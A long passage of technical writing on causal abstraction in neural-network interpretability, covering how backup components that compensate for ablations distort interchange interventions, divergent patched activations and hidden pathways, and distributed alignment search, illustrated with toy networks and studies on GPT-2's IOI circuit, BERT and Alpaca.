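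Beckers and Halpern found the same kind of failure in an example from physics. The low-level variables are an object's mass, velocity and height, and the high-level variables are its kinetic and potential energy. If the mass is fixed at any positive value, every combination of energies can still be produced by some velocity and height. Fixing the mass therefore translates to the empty intervention, so the high-level model predicts no change. But doubling the mass of a moving object above the ground doubles both energies. Both failures occur because ω is determined by all the values the free variables could take, while the outcome depends on their actual values.

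The translation also depends on the range of values declared for B, even when the network and its weights stay the same. Suppose the researcher declares that B lies between −2g and 2g, the range it covers while P stays between −1 and 1. If g is below 1/2, no value of B in this range can outweigh a clamp of P at −1. All compatible states then have S = −1, so the clamp translates to "set S to −1" and the abstraction correctly predicts a flip on the input +1.

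### Total and partial maps

The merged map used so far is total, meaning it gives S a value for every pair of numbers that P and B could hold. Beckers and Halpern require total maps, but Geiger and colleagues also allow partial maps, which leave some activations without a high-level value.

Researchers seldom write down a rule such as "the sign of the sum". Geiger and colleagues describe a construction that needs only the two models, an assignment of activations to high-level variables, and a translation of the inputs. The researcher runs both models on the same input and records the activations that belong to a high-level variable, along with that variable's value. Those activations then represent that value. Activations that no input produces have no assigned value. If two inputs give the same activations but different high-level values, the alignment fails.

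In the invented network, the inputs produce only two pairs of values for P and B. The pair (1, 0) stands for S = +1, and (−1, 0) stands for S = −1. Setting P to 0 gives (0, gs), which no input produces, so the partial map makes no prediction about the ablation. Clamping P to −s gives (−s, 2gs). Although −s is an ordinary value for P, no input produces it together with B = 2gs, so the map makes no prediction here either.

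| What S stands for | Values the map covers | Prediction for P set to 0 | Prediction for P set to −s |
|---|---|---|---|
| P alone | +1 and −1 | none | output flips; right if g < 1/2 |
| P alone | all numbers | output is +1; wrong on input −1 | output flips; right if g < 1/2 |
| P and B merged | all pairs | no change; right | no change; right if g > 1/2 |
| P and B merged | pairs that inputs produce | none | none |

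The partial merged map still predicts that the output will flip when the experimenter replaces both values with those from the other input. The output does flip for every g, because the replacement holds B at 0 and B cannot respond to the change in P. The abstraction is therefore exact however strong the compensation is.

The restriction is severe in larger models too. Geiger and colleagues set a network's weights by hand so that it would decide whether two pairs of shapes are both matched or both unmatched. Three shapes in four positions give 81 inputs. The map covers the 81 runs without intervention, 6,561 interventions that take activations from one other input, and 531,441 that take them from two. Geiger and colleagues checked the equation for exact abstraction in all these cases, and it held. When it does not always hold, the share of cases in which the outputs match is called the interchange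 intervention accuracy. The map still leaves out infinitely many interventions, including nearly every ablation, because the hidden neurons take real values.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call an abstraction of this type input-restricted and note that it is weaker than a strong abstraction. They also prove that if a researcher may transform each layer's activations with any invertible function before aligning them with high-level variables, then, under some further assumptions, any algorithm for a task is an input-restricted abstraction of any network that solves the task. The main assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so that no information about the input is lost. The others concern the set of inputs, the outputs each layer can produce and whether the network is large enough to accommodate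 the algorithm's steps. The proof does not undermine the alignments of P and B, which use the components as they are, but it does mean that an input-restricted abstraction is informative only if something also limits the choice of alignment.

### Choosing the allowed interventions

The merged total map could be made exact by ruling out the interventions that break it. It is exact if the allowed interventions on P and B are the following:

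- setting P and B together to any values;
- setting P alone to a number whose size is below g/(1 − g), or to any number if g = 1;
- setting B alone to a number whose size is below 1.

Beckers and Halpern fix their physics example in the same way. They allow only the empty intervention and interventions that set mass, velocity and height together, which rules out setting the mass alone. The energies are then an exact abstraction, though not a strong one.

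There are often practical reasons for such a restriction. Rubenstein and colleagues describe a room with two light bulbs and a switch that nobody can reach. Someone can remove a bulb but cannot turn one on, so the model of the room allows only interventions that set a bulb to "off". In a neural network, an experimenter can set any activation to any number, so the reason for excluding an intervention has to come from the purpose of the explanation. Beckers and Halpern describe the allowed interventions as the ones we care about for some reason or other, which leaves the choice open.

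If the researcher leaves out interventions merely because the prediction failed, the abstraction loses its content. Beckers and Halpern give an extreme example with two unrelated deterministic models, each in a single fixed situation and with only the empty intervention allowed. Under Rubenstein and colleagues' definition, each model is an exact transformation of the other, because the state map only has to send one outcome to the other. Beckers and Halpern's general point is that a small set of allowed interventions places few constraints on the high-level model.

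One principled restriction would be to allow only activations that some input produces. A researcher could defend it by arguing that the explanation is about the network's normal operation, and that ablations can create states that never occur in normal operation. But most of the evidence on compensation comes from ablations, and an abstraction restricted in this way makes no predictions about most of them. Under this restriction, the small effect of ablating P is not evidence for or against the high-level model.

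### Does compensation support the higher-level explanation?

One can also argue that compensation favours high-level explanations. If B makes up for changes in P, the sign of P + B stays the same while P varies. That would make S a better variable than P for explaining the output, much as the temperature of a gas is often more useful than the velocity of one molecule.

Geiger and colleagues connect marginalisation and value merges with two ideas from the philosophy of causation that support the argument. One is stability, which they trace to David Lewis and James Woodward. A cause is stable if it brings about its effect across many changes in background conditions. If the researcher marginalises B, B becomes part of the background, and the effect of P depends heavily on it. When g is above 1/2, clamping P to −s flips the output if the experimenter holds B at 0, but not if B is free to respond.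 The effect of S does not vary in this way, because the output always equals S.

The other idea is proportionality, which comes from Stephen Yablo. Suppose a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since this suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one. Citing P = +1 as the cause of the output +1 is similarly misleading. It suggests that the output would have been different if P had been 0, but B would have kept it the same. Citing S = +1 suggests only that the output would have been −1 if S had been −1, which is true.

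The argument holds only if the compensation is complete enough, because S is insensitive to a clamp of strength c only when g exceeds c/(1 + c). In language models compensation is often incomplete, and for single heads on ordinary text it varies widely between tokens. Suppose g is 0.8 on half the sentences in a dataset and 0.4 on the other half. The average is 0.6, above the threshold of 1/2 for a clamp to −s, but the clamp still flips the output on the sentences where g is 0.4, so S is sensitive to P there.

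The invented network also makes compensation look more effective than it would usually be. After a zero ablation of P, even a tiny g preserves the output, because nothing else affects it. If another component contributed −0.4s to the sum regardless of interventions, the intact sum would be 0.6s and the sum after the ablation would be (g − 0.4)s, so the output would be preserved only if g were above 0.4.

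Merging P and B also gives up the claim that P carries S, even if compensation is complete. The same total merged map and high-level model apply to a second network with the roles reversed, where B = s and P = g(s − B). The explanation therefore doesn't identify which component carries S in the intact network, which may be the main thing someone studying a circuit wants to know. In the IOI circuit, a merged explanation would identify a group of heads that produces the name, but not the three name movers within that group.

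The group of merged components may also have to grow. Merging the name movers with their eight backups would leave out the two negative heads, which also compensate, and the final normalisation, which isn't a head. Each addition makes the merged variable less sensitive to changes in its parts and weakens the claim about where the computation happens. If the group grows to include the whole residual stream near the end of the network, we learn little more from the high-level model than that the network has computed the answer by that point.

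In the intact network, P carries s on every input and B contributes nothing. When g is below 1/2, changing P alone to its value on the other input flips the output, as the alignment with P predicts. A defender of the merged variable might still say the claim about P was wrong, because removing P does not change the output. But that result shows only that the network can do without P, which is compatible with P alone supplying s when it is present.

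## What interchange interventions detect and what they miss

The merged alignment is exact when limited to activations that some input produces, but it then cannot be used to predict the effects of ablations. Interchange interventions are limited in the same way, because every value they put into a network comes from a run on an actual input. They are the basic test of a causal abstraction, and compensation can distort their results in more than one way.

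### The procedure and its score

In an interchange intervention, the experimenter runs the network on a source input, records the activations that stand for one high-level variable, and copies them into a run on a base input. The experimenter then makes the same swap in the high-level model and checks whether its final output matches the network's.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with their network that decides whether two pairs of shapes are both matched or both unmatched. The high-level model has one variable for each pair, which is true if the pair matches, and it returns true if the two variables agree. In the network, four neurons of the first hidden layer stand for the first variable and the other four for the second. In the base input (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), only the first pair matches, so the output is false. In the source input (square, triangle, triangle,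 triangle), only the second pair matches, so the output is also false. If the first variable takes its value from the source, both variables are false and the high-level model returns true. Copying the values of the first four neurons from the source run into the base run makes the network return true as well. This is strong evidence for the alignment, because neither input gives that answer by itself.

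Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. Geiger and colleagues define it relative to a probability distribution over interventions, so the score depends on which pairs of inputs the experimenter draws. If base and source were always the same input, swaps would change nothing and IIA would only compare the two models' ordinary outputs. IIA is more demanding when the inputs differ, and the Stanford AI Lab reports networks that have perfect accuracy on a task but imperfect IIA.

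Interchange interventions take values from real runs, so every swapped activation has a definite high-level value, which a vector of zeros lacks. Each swapped activation is ordinary on its own, but the intervention combines it with activations from a different input, and there may be no input that produces both.

### Compensation and the score

In the invented network where P copies the input s and its backup B adds g(s − P), suppose again that S stands for P alone. The two inputs, +1 and −1, give four ordered pairs of base and source. In two pairs the base and source are the same, so the swap changes nothing and the models agree. In the other two, which I will call contrasting pairs, the swap sets P to −s and the high-level model predicts that the output flips.

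If g is 0.3, B responds with 0.6s and the sum is −0.4s. The output flips on both contrasting pairs, so IIA is 1. Without B the sum would have been −s, so compensation has reduced the size of its change from 2 to 1.4, or by 30%. IIA doesn't reflect this reduction because the output depends only on the sum's sign. If g is 0.7, B responds with 1.4s, the sum is 0.4s and the output stays the same. IIA is now 0 on contrasting pairs. It is 0.5 on pairs drawn uniformly at random, but only because these include non-contrasting pairs, which don't test the effect of the swap.

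When the experimenter swaps P and B together, B stays at 0 and IIA is 1 for both values of g. At g = 0.7, adding B to the alignment raises IIA from 0 to 1. Adding an irrelevant component would have left it at 0, so the increase is evidence that B matters. At g = 0.3, IIA is 1 with or without B, so it provides no evidence that B matters.

The final normalisation of a transformer is a real case of compensation that a thresholded score cannot detect, because rescaling cannot change which of two tokens has the higher logit, if we ignore the constants in the logits.

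A researcher can avoid the threshold by scoring the size of the logit margin, but the conclusion then depends on the measure. Asiaee evaluated a fixed circuit with three measures: probability, logit difference and the divergence between the two output distributions. At swap probabilities of up to 0.2, the three were statistically indistinguishable, with fidelity estimates between 0.94 and 0.99. Their confidence intervals separated at 0.5, where the stronger intervention also disturbs the rest of the network more.

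An average also hides which pairs fail. In the earlier mixed dataset, where g is 0.8 on half of the sentences and 0.4 on the rest, IIA on contrasting pairs is 0.5. Random pairs with g = 0.7 throughout get the same score, but the abstraction is correct for half of the sentences in the first case and fails on every pair that tests it in the second. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes recording success for each pair of inputs and looking for subsets of inputs that are consistent under interchange. In the mixed dataset, this could separate the sentences with weak compensation from the rest.

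### A backup that only an ablation triggers

Now replace the backup with a gated one:

B = s if P is exactly 0, and B = 0 otherwise

Every swap gives P the value +1 or −1, so B stays at 0 and the output flips whenever the high-level model predicts it, which makes IIA 1 with S aligned to P alone. Measuring the margin would not lower IIA, because the sum is exactly −s. But if the experimenter sets P to 0, B supplies s and the output doesn't change.

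A wider gate, with the backup responding whenever P is between −½ and ½, gives the same results because no input puts P in that range. Mean ablation triggers this backup by setting P to 0, the average of +1 and −1, so a researcher using it would conclude that the network can do without P. Resample ablation never triggers the backup because it only gives P values that real inputs produce, and a researcher using it would conclude that the network needs P.

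| Test | g = 0.3 | g = 0.7 | Gated backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIA for P alone, contrasting pairs | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| IIA for P alone, random pairs | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| IIA for P and B together | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output after P is set to 0 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

IIA can miss partial compensation because it counts only whether the output matches, and it can miss compensation for an absent signal because interchange interventions replace the signal but never remove it. The score of 1 in the last column correctly indicates that P carries s and that giving P different content changes the answer, but it doesn't support a prediction about the network when P carries nothing.

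It is unclear whether language models contain backups with such a gate. This could be checked directly in the IOI circuit by swapping the name movers' outputs between sentences, separately zero-ablating the same heads, and comparing the backups' contributions. If the backups responded strongly to the ablation but only slightly to the swap, that would suggest a gate.

### Causes that no single intervention reveals

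Mueller argues that tests like these inherit a weakness from the counterfactual theory of causation. In David Lewis's version, event B depends causally on event A if B would have occurred with A and would not have occurred without A. When several causes are each sufficient for an effect, the effect depends on none of them in this sense. For example, if Suzy's throw and Billy's throw would each have broken the bottle alone, the breaking depends on neither throw.

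Suppose that two neurons are on for one class of inputs and off for the other, and that either neuron alone switches the output on. Turning one off doesn't change the output, because the other is still on. But when both are off, turning one on switches the output on. Mueller therefore recommends testing in both directions, injecting a high activation where a component is inactive and removing it where the component is active. An IIA test does this automatically if it draws pairs in both directions. Each neuron would score 0.5 on contrasting pairs, with all the failures in one direction. In the network with g = 0.7, the swap fails in both directions. A one-sided failure suggests redundancy rather than compensation, at least in networks this simple.

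Mueller thinks that ordinary ablations would find the primary component, and that the backup would appear once the primary is removed. The first claim holds only if the backup compensates only partly, or if the experimenter measures direct effects. The second claim is right, and Wang and colleagues found their backups this way.

Compensation also makes dependence intransitive. Mueller gives an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder. Likewise, at g = 0.7, B depends on P and the output depends on B, but swapping P doesn't change the output. An experimenter who looks only at the output will miss the link from P to B.

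Measuring effects on an intermediate component instead of the model's prediction can recover such links. Mueller reran a circuit search that had originally explained how Pythia-70M continues numbered lists, this time looking for what drives one attention feature that promotes the next item in a sequence. The new search found features for particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences, including some that the original circuit had left out. The drawback is a longer explanation, since many components affect at least one other component.

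Joint interventions can in principle find every cause that single ones miss, but there are too many to test them all. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which gives 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and 2¹⁴⁴ subsets of all sizes. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds a set by adding one component at a time. This suits backups, because the search can start from a known primary. When two neurons saturate a third, neither has much effect by itself, so the search may have no starting point.

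A joint intervention can also show what information a backup carries. Suppose P is set to 0 both in a source run on −1 and in a base run on +1. In the source run, B is −g, or −1 if it is gated. Copying that value into the base run changes the output from +1 to −1, so with P at 0, B passes the same test that P passes in the intact network. No ordinary interchange intervention could show this, because B is 0 on every input while P is intact, and copying its value changes nothing.

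In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) give broader evidence that the components an explanation omits also need testing. For each of ten simulated systems, they used more than thirty measures to score a generally accepted explanation and some deliberately broken variants. The only measures that reliably separated the valid explanations from the broken ones were causal measures that included interventions on variables the explanation leaves out. Méloux and colleagues also point out that perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) does not guarantee a valid abstraction, because IIA compares outputs and the intermediate variables may still disagree.

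If S stands for P alone, B is one of the variables left out. Replacing B with its value on another input changes nothing, because B is 0 in both runs. To learn anything by intervening on B, the experimenter has to set it to a value that no intact run produces, such as −2s, or disturb P first. A check on omitted components can therefore miss the same things that IIA misses.

### Patched states outside the natural distribution

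Using values that no intact run produces has its own drawback, since the network may respond to them in ways it otherwise never does. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that interchange interventions often have this problem too. They call a patched state divergent if it lies outside the natural distribution, meaning the activations that actual inputs produce.

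Grant and colleagues' simplest example has two neurons whose natural activations fill a disc of radius r. With the disc's centre as the origin, suppose the source is at the right edge, (r, 0), and the base is at the top, (0, r). Copying the first neuron's activation from the source into the base gives (r, r). This point is √2 · r from the centre, about 41% further out than any natural one, although each coordinate is a value that some input produces. They prove that if swaps of single coordinates always stay within the natural set, that set must contain every combination of its coordinates' values. Among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the axes have this property.

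Grant and colleagues also tested three methods that researchers use on language models. One adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation. Another replaces activations with the reconstructions of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features. The third swaps learned directions between inputs. All three produced activations whose distribution was further from the natural one than that of a natural comparison sample. They stress that this alone doesn't show that the methods' conclusions are wrong.

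Some divergence is harmless. If the next step multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, then adding v to h doesn't change the result, because W(h + v) = Wh. A swap may also give a variable an unusual size without changing its sign, which doesn't matter if later layers use only the sign. But whether divergence is harmless depends on the claim being tested. Adding v can change the individual multiplications within the matrix product without changing the final product, so it could still mislead someone studying those multiplications.

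Divergence is pernicious when it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural activations in a given context but becomes active and affects behaviour under an intervention. They construct a small classifier with three hidden units, the third of which is 0 on every natural example of either class. Adding the average difference between the classes makes the classifier label both class-B examples as class A, as intended, but in one of them the score comes entirely from the normally inactive third unit.

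Another of their examples uses an ordinary interchange intervention. A layer computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and the network's decision depends on the sign of y. On every input h₁ equals h₂, so these two cancel and h₃ and h₄ determine the answer. Let the base be (1, 1, 1, 1), with y = 1, and the source (3, 3, −1, −1), with y = −1. Copying only h₂ gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1, so the network returns the source's answer. With base and source exchanged, the swap gives (3, 1, −1, −1) and y = 1, which again matches the source. On these two inputs, the hypothesis that h₂ carries the answer has an IIA of 1, and it is false. Swapping h₁ and h₂ together exposes it, because they cancel again and the answer doesn't change. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models, though it could arise if the layer's inputs vary in only a few directions.

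B is a hidden pathway by their definition. In the intact network, s and P are equal on every input. A contrasting swap makes them differ, and B responds to the difference. The hidden pathways in their examples push the output towards the predicted answer and make a false explanation look true. A strong backup instead pushes the output back towards the original answer and can make a true claim about P look false, so a failed interchange intervention is no easier to interpret than a successful one.

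A hidden pathway can also be active without affecting the result on the tested inputs. Grant and colleagues extend their small classifier with a context value that, on its own, must exceed 1 to produce a third class, C. After the patch, a value above 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested only lower values would see the patch work as intended every time. High IIA on one set of inputs may therefore not carry over to another.

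### Keeping patched activations close to natural ones

As a remedy, Grant and colleagues propose adding a training objective, the counterfactual latent loss, to methods that learn which directions to swap. For each swap, they collect natural activations from inputs on which the high-level variables already have the values that the swap should produce, and average them to get the counterfactual latent vector. The loss penalises patched activations for their distance from this vector and for pointing in a different direction.

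Giving this loss a small weight reduced divergence in a 7-billion-parameter language model without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task with ten classes, Grant and colleagues trained one alignment on behaviour alone and another on a version of the loss that covers only the directions carrying high-level variables. The distance between patched and natural activations was 0.032 for the first and 0.007 for the second, while IIA was above 0.99 for both. The second alignment also did better on classes outside its training set. Across runs, divergence in training explained 73% of the variance in IIA on those classes.

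These results make divergence a useful warning sign, but the loss reduces all divergence, harmful or not. Grant and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that a smaller divergence doesn't rule out an active hidden pathway. The loss also couldn't prevent B from responding. Swapping P gives it exactly the value it has on the other input, so there is no distance left to reduce, even though P no longer matches the rest of the network.

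The same limit applies to checks that examine only the patched activation. For example, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that the patched activations in Gemma 3 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long, similar to the natural variation between trials. This makes it unlikely that the interventions merely disrupted the model, but it doesn't show which route produced the answer.

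Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how well such distances work by adding hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but some interventions activated them. When an intervention produced the expected answer, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off and checked whether the answer changed. If it did, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

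Liu and Chen then tested how often a distance measure would rank an intervention that succeeded through the wrong mechanism as more unusual than one that succeeded through the right one. Guessing would give 0.5. For choosing between "he" and "she", two measures of distance from nearby natural activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so interventions that worked through a planted pathway were usually closer to natural activations than those that worked properly. They suggest that small, ordinary-looking changes could change the decision through a planted pathway, while the genuine pathway often needed a larger change.

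Their alternative is to rerun the patched network while keeping each later MLP neuron within the range it has in natural runs that give the same output, and to measure how much of the decision disappears. When the pathways pushed individual neurons out of range, this test scored between 0.82 and 1.00. It did much worse, scoring between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models, when a pathway spread over 128 neurons and kept each of them within its usual range, so that only their combination was unusual.

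In the unmodified models, no successful swap of a full activation relied on out-of-range neurons for more than a typical decision margin. This offers some reassurance about ordinary interchange interventions, but it is limited because the criterion depends on neurons leaving their range. In the models with planted pathways, it detected 80 to 94% of the successful swaps that worked through the wrong mechanism when neurons left their range, and at most 2.6% when they didn't.

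The downstream test can also be applied to swaps that fail to change the output. At g = 0.7, swapping P leaves a sum of 0.4s and the same output. B is always 0 in natural runs with that output, and holding B at 0 after the swap changes the sum to −s. This reverses the decision, with a loss of 1.4 times the natural margin, so the unchanged output depended on activity absent from natural runs. The method would need to be extended to test the IOI backups, which are attention heads, because it covers MLP neurons at the last token. Liu and Chen also warn that restricting some units may trigger compensation in later ones.

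### Ordinary mechanism or product of the patch

A response to a patch can come from the network's own weights without being part of its normal operation. Patches change activations and leave the weights alone, so every response comes from those weights, and counting them all would make every hidden pathway part of the mechanism. Liu and Chen treat a successful patch as suspect if the decision depends on downstream computation that doesn't occur in natural runs with the same output. We can apply their criterion to compensation too.

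Copy suppression passes easily because L10H7 should treat a swapped-in name from the sentence like any other repeated word. A high-level model that omits this head rightly loses accuracy, because it leaves out something the network does all the time.

The backup name movers are harder to classify. They use little of their capacity on IOI sentences, so their full response to an intervention looks like a product of the patch. But they also move names in other kinds of text, where the same activity is ordinary. Their classification therefore depends on which inputs count as natural. Liu and Chen estimated natural ranges from the same templated prompts that they intervened on, and some of the activity they flag might fall within ranges estimated from a wider sample of text.

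Finding inputs on which P fails without any intervention would help show whether B matters in normal operation. Suppose that P has the wrong sign on one input in a hundred. With g = 0.7, B brings the sum back to 0.4s and the network still answers correctly. A swap then puts P and B into a state that also occurs without intervention, and an explanation that mentions only P is wrong about those inputs even when nothing is patched. If there are no such inputs, B's response shows how the network tolerates damage, and an account of its normal operation can leave B out. The iterative inference hypothesis, that later heads correct the errors of earlier ones, implies that such inputs should exist for name moving. A researcher could look for IOI sentences on which the name movers attend to the wrong name and check whether the backups contribute more there.

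## Distributed alignment search and variables that no single component carries

Every interchange intervention described so far required the researcher to specify in advance which neurons or heads represent a high-level variable. This is hard in a network that compensates, because the relevant value may depend on several components. It is also hard in other networks, because one neuron often contributes to several variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the alignment between variables and activations instead. DAS searches for directions in activation space, so a variable can correspond to a weighted mixture of many activations.

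### A rotation worked by hand

Geiger and colleagues explain the idea with a tiny network that computes logical AND. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are 0 or 1, and it has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The output is true if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network is always right. The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the hidden layer is the input rotated by 20°.

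The high-level model has two variables, V1 and V2, which copy the first and second inputs, and it returns true if both are true. Suppose we align V1 with h₁ and V2 with h₂. Let the base be (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). If V1 takes its value from the source, both variables are true and the model returns true. In the network, h₁ takes the value 0.60 from the source and h₂ keeps its base value of 0.94. The sum is 1.54, so the network returns false and the alignment fails.

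Now rotate the hidden layer back by 20° before swapping anything:

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂

y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂

These new coordinates equal x₁ and x₂. The base has y = (0, 1) and the source has y = (1, 1). Taking y₁ from the source gives (1, 1), and rotating this back to the neurons gives h = (0.60, 1.28). The sum is 1.88 and the network returns true, as predicted. The network has an exact alignment, but neither neuron carries V1 by itself.

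For a single direction v of length 1, the patched activation is

h_patched = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

In the example, v is (0.94, 0.34). The base's projection on v is 0 and the source's is 1, so the patch adds v to the base activation (−0.34, 0.94), which gives (0.60, 1.28) again. If the subspace has several directions at right angles to one another, the patch replaces the projection on each of them. The part of the activation outside the subspace keeps its base value.

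### How DAS learns the rotation

In a real network, nobody knows the right angle. The researcher chooses a place to intervene, such as the residual stream at one token after one layer, and the number of dimensions each variable may occupy. DAS then learns an orthogonal matrix R that rotates (and possibly reflects) the activation into new coordinates. It assigns a block of those coordinates to each variable.

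Each training example consists of a base input, one or more source inputs, and the output that the high-level model gives after the corresponding swap. This output is the counterfactual label. The network runs on the base with the chosen coordinates taken from the source, and the loss is

loss = −Σ log p(counterfactual label | base, patched coordinates)

Gradient descent adjusts R to reduce this loss. The network's weights and the high-level model stay frozen, so training changes only the alignment. The loss depends only on the final output, so it doesn't measure how natural the patched activation is or which components produced the information in the chosen subspace.

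The score is again interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Because DAS selects the rotation that does best on its training pairs, IIA on those pairs can be too high, and held-out pairs give a fairer test. Geiger and colleagues report scores on training data, each the best of three runs. Sutter and colleagues later repeated some of the experiments with a held-out test set and found the same broad pattern for linear maps.

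### The original experiments

The first experiment used a network trained to decide whether two pairs of objects are both matched or both unmatched, the same kind of task as the hand-set network's. DAS found an alignment in the first layer with an IIA of 1.00 for a high-level model with one variable per pair. A search over groups of neurons reached only 0.60, and the neuron-based alignment closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. By the third layer, even DAS scored no more than 0.53.

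Geiger and colleagues also tested two other high-level models that solve the task perfectly. The model whose only variable is the identity of the first object stayed near chance in every layer. The model whose only variable is whether the first pair matches scored up to 0.99. This high score does not count against the two-variable model, because marginalising that model's second variable gives the same one-variable model.

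The second experiment used BERT, a language model from 2018, fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence implies another that differs from it in one word. For example, talking to someone in a taxi implies talking to someone in a car, but a negation reverses the direction of the implication. The high-level model has one variable for whether there is a negation and another for whether the first word implies the second. In layer 9, DAS again reached an IIA of 1.00.

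They then trained a second rotation within each learned subspace to see whether it could be split further. In the equality network, the subspace for "the first pair matches" could not be split to reveal the identity of the first object (IIA about 0.5). In BERT, the subspace for "the first word implies the second" could be split almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. BERT was storing the two words there, and later layers could compute their relation. A perfect IIA for a variable therefore doesn't show that the network has already computed that variable where DAS finds it.

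### Boundless DAS on Alpaca

The original method needs a separate run for each number of dimensions the researcher wants to try. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which also learns this number during training. It gives each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much of its value comes from the source. The weights move toward 0 or 1 during training, until each coordinate is either entirely inside a variable's subspace or entirely outside it.

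One study applied distributed alignment search to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters fine-tuned to follow instructions. The prompt gives a lower limit, an upper limit and an amount of money, and Alpaca should answer "Yes" only if the amount lies between the limits. It answers correctly 85% of the time. The study compared four high-level models, all of which always give the right answer, so behaviour alone could not separate them.

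| High-level model | What DAS had to find | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 |
| Left and right boundary | whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 |
| Midpoint distance | the midpoint between the limits | 0.70 |
| Bracket identity | the two limits as one interval | 0.72 |

The gap is larger than the difference between these scores, because the models have different baselines. With a random rotation in place of the learned one, the first two models score about 0.50 and the last two about 0.60, depending on how often each swap should change the answer. Every score is a maximum over many layers and token positions, so all of them are somewhat optimistic. Where DAS succeeded, a variable needed only 5 to 10% of the available dimensions.

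Wu and colleagues also tested whether the alignments carried over to new conditions. An alignment learned for limits of $5.49 and $8.49 worked equally well for $2.51 and $5.51, with an IIA of 0.95. Alignments also held when irrelevant text preceded the instruction and when the answers changed from "Yes" and "No" to "True" and "False", with an IIA of 0.83 for each change. On prompts that Alpaca gets wrong, IIA was still 0.71, which suggests that Alpaca uses the same variables on them and that the errors arise elsewhere.

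More recent methods mostly extend the search. HyperDAS, a 2025 method that Sutter and colleagues mention, uses an additional network to find where a variable is stored. The counterfactual latent loss of Grant and colleagues, described earlier, penalizes unnatural patched activations. Neither method makes the alignment depend on which component wrote the information, and this matters a great deal when components compensate for one another.

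### A variable held in a sum

Once a primary component and its backup have both written to the residual stream, a direction in the stream can carry their sum. DAS can find such a direction even if the researcher doesn't know that a backup exists.

In the invented network, the primary P copies the input s, the backup B adds g(s − P), and the output is the sign of P + B. Let the stream after both have two coordinates, (P, B). On the input +1 it is (1, 0) and on −1 it is (−1, 0). The sum corresponds to the direction (1, 1)/√2. Swapping along it from −1 into +1 subtracts 1 from each coordinate:

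(1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1)

The sum is now −1 and the output flips. This holds for every g, because B has already written its output and can't change it. The sum has the same value as in the source run, although neither coordinate does.

The direction also works when P is ablated and B compensates. Suppose g is 0.7 and the experimenter sets P to 0 in both runs. The stream is then (0, 0.7) for the input +1 and (0, −0.7) for −1. The same swap gives (−0.7, 0), and the output flips again. The sum carries the variable in both cases, although the component that carries it changes from P in the intact network to B after the ablation.

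However, training on intact runs doesn't single out this direction. Let θ be the angle between the swapped direction and P's own axis. Any θ between −22.5° and 67.5° flips the output on intact runs, so these directions all have an IIA of 1. If the loss keeps falling as the margin widens, it is lowest at 22.5°, where the swap also changes B's coordinate and moves the sum past −1.

| Direction swapped | Sum after the swap, intact runs | Sum after the swap, P set to 0 in both runs |
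|---|---|---|
| P's own axis (0°) | −1 | 0.7, no flip |
| Lowest loss (22.5°) | −1.41 | 0 |
| The sum (45°) | −1 | −0.7 |

All three directions have the same IIA on the intact network, but after the ablation, intervening on the first has no effect and intervening on the second leaves the sum at the threshold. A researcher who wants the variable to survive compensation should therefore include ablated runs in the training data, or at least in the test. This problem would not arise if P and B wrote along the same direction in the stream.

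Even the right direction doesn't identify which component produced the value, a limitation it shares with merging P and B. It also doesn't predict the effect of ablating P, because the intact stream, and therefore the result of DAS, is the same for every g. The alignment supports a claim about what later layers read from the stream at that point, but finding out what wrote it requires other experiments.

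Applying DAS to P's output may not answer that, because the learned subspace can bypass the backup. Suppose P writes two numbers that both equal s. The network's output uses the first, and the backup B turns on only when the second doesn't match the input. With g = 0.7, swapping both numbers triggers the backup and leaves the network's output unchanged. Swapping only the first flips the network's output, because the second still matches the input and B stays at 0. DAS would learn to swap only the first, and its IIA would be 1 even though replacing all of P's output doesn't change the network's output.

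Something like this could happen in the IOI circuit, where McDougall and colleagues' results suggest that most backup heads respond to something other than the logit-raising part of the name movers' output. Intervening on a subspace limited to that part might change the model's answer while hardly activating those backup heads.

### Subspaces that work through dormant directions

An interpretability illusion can also explain why swapping one subspace succeeds where swapping the whole component fails. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how the patch can make the network behave as though a variable had changed, but through a normally inactive pathway.

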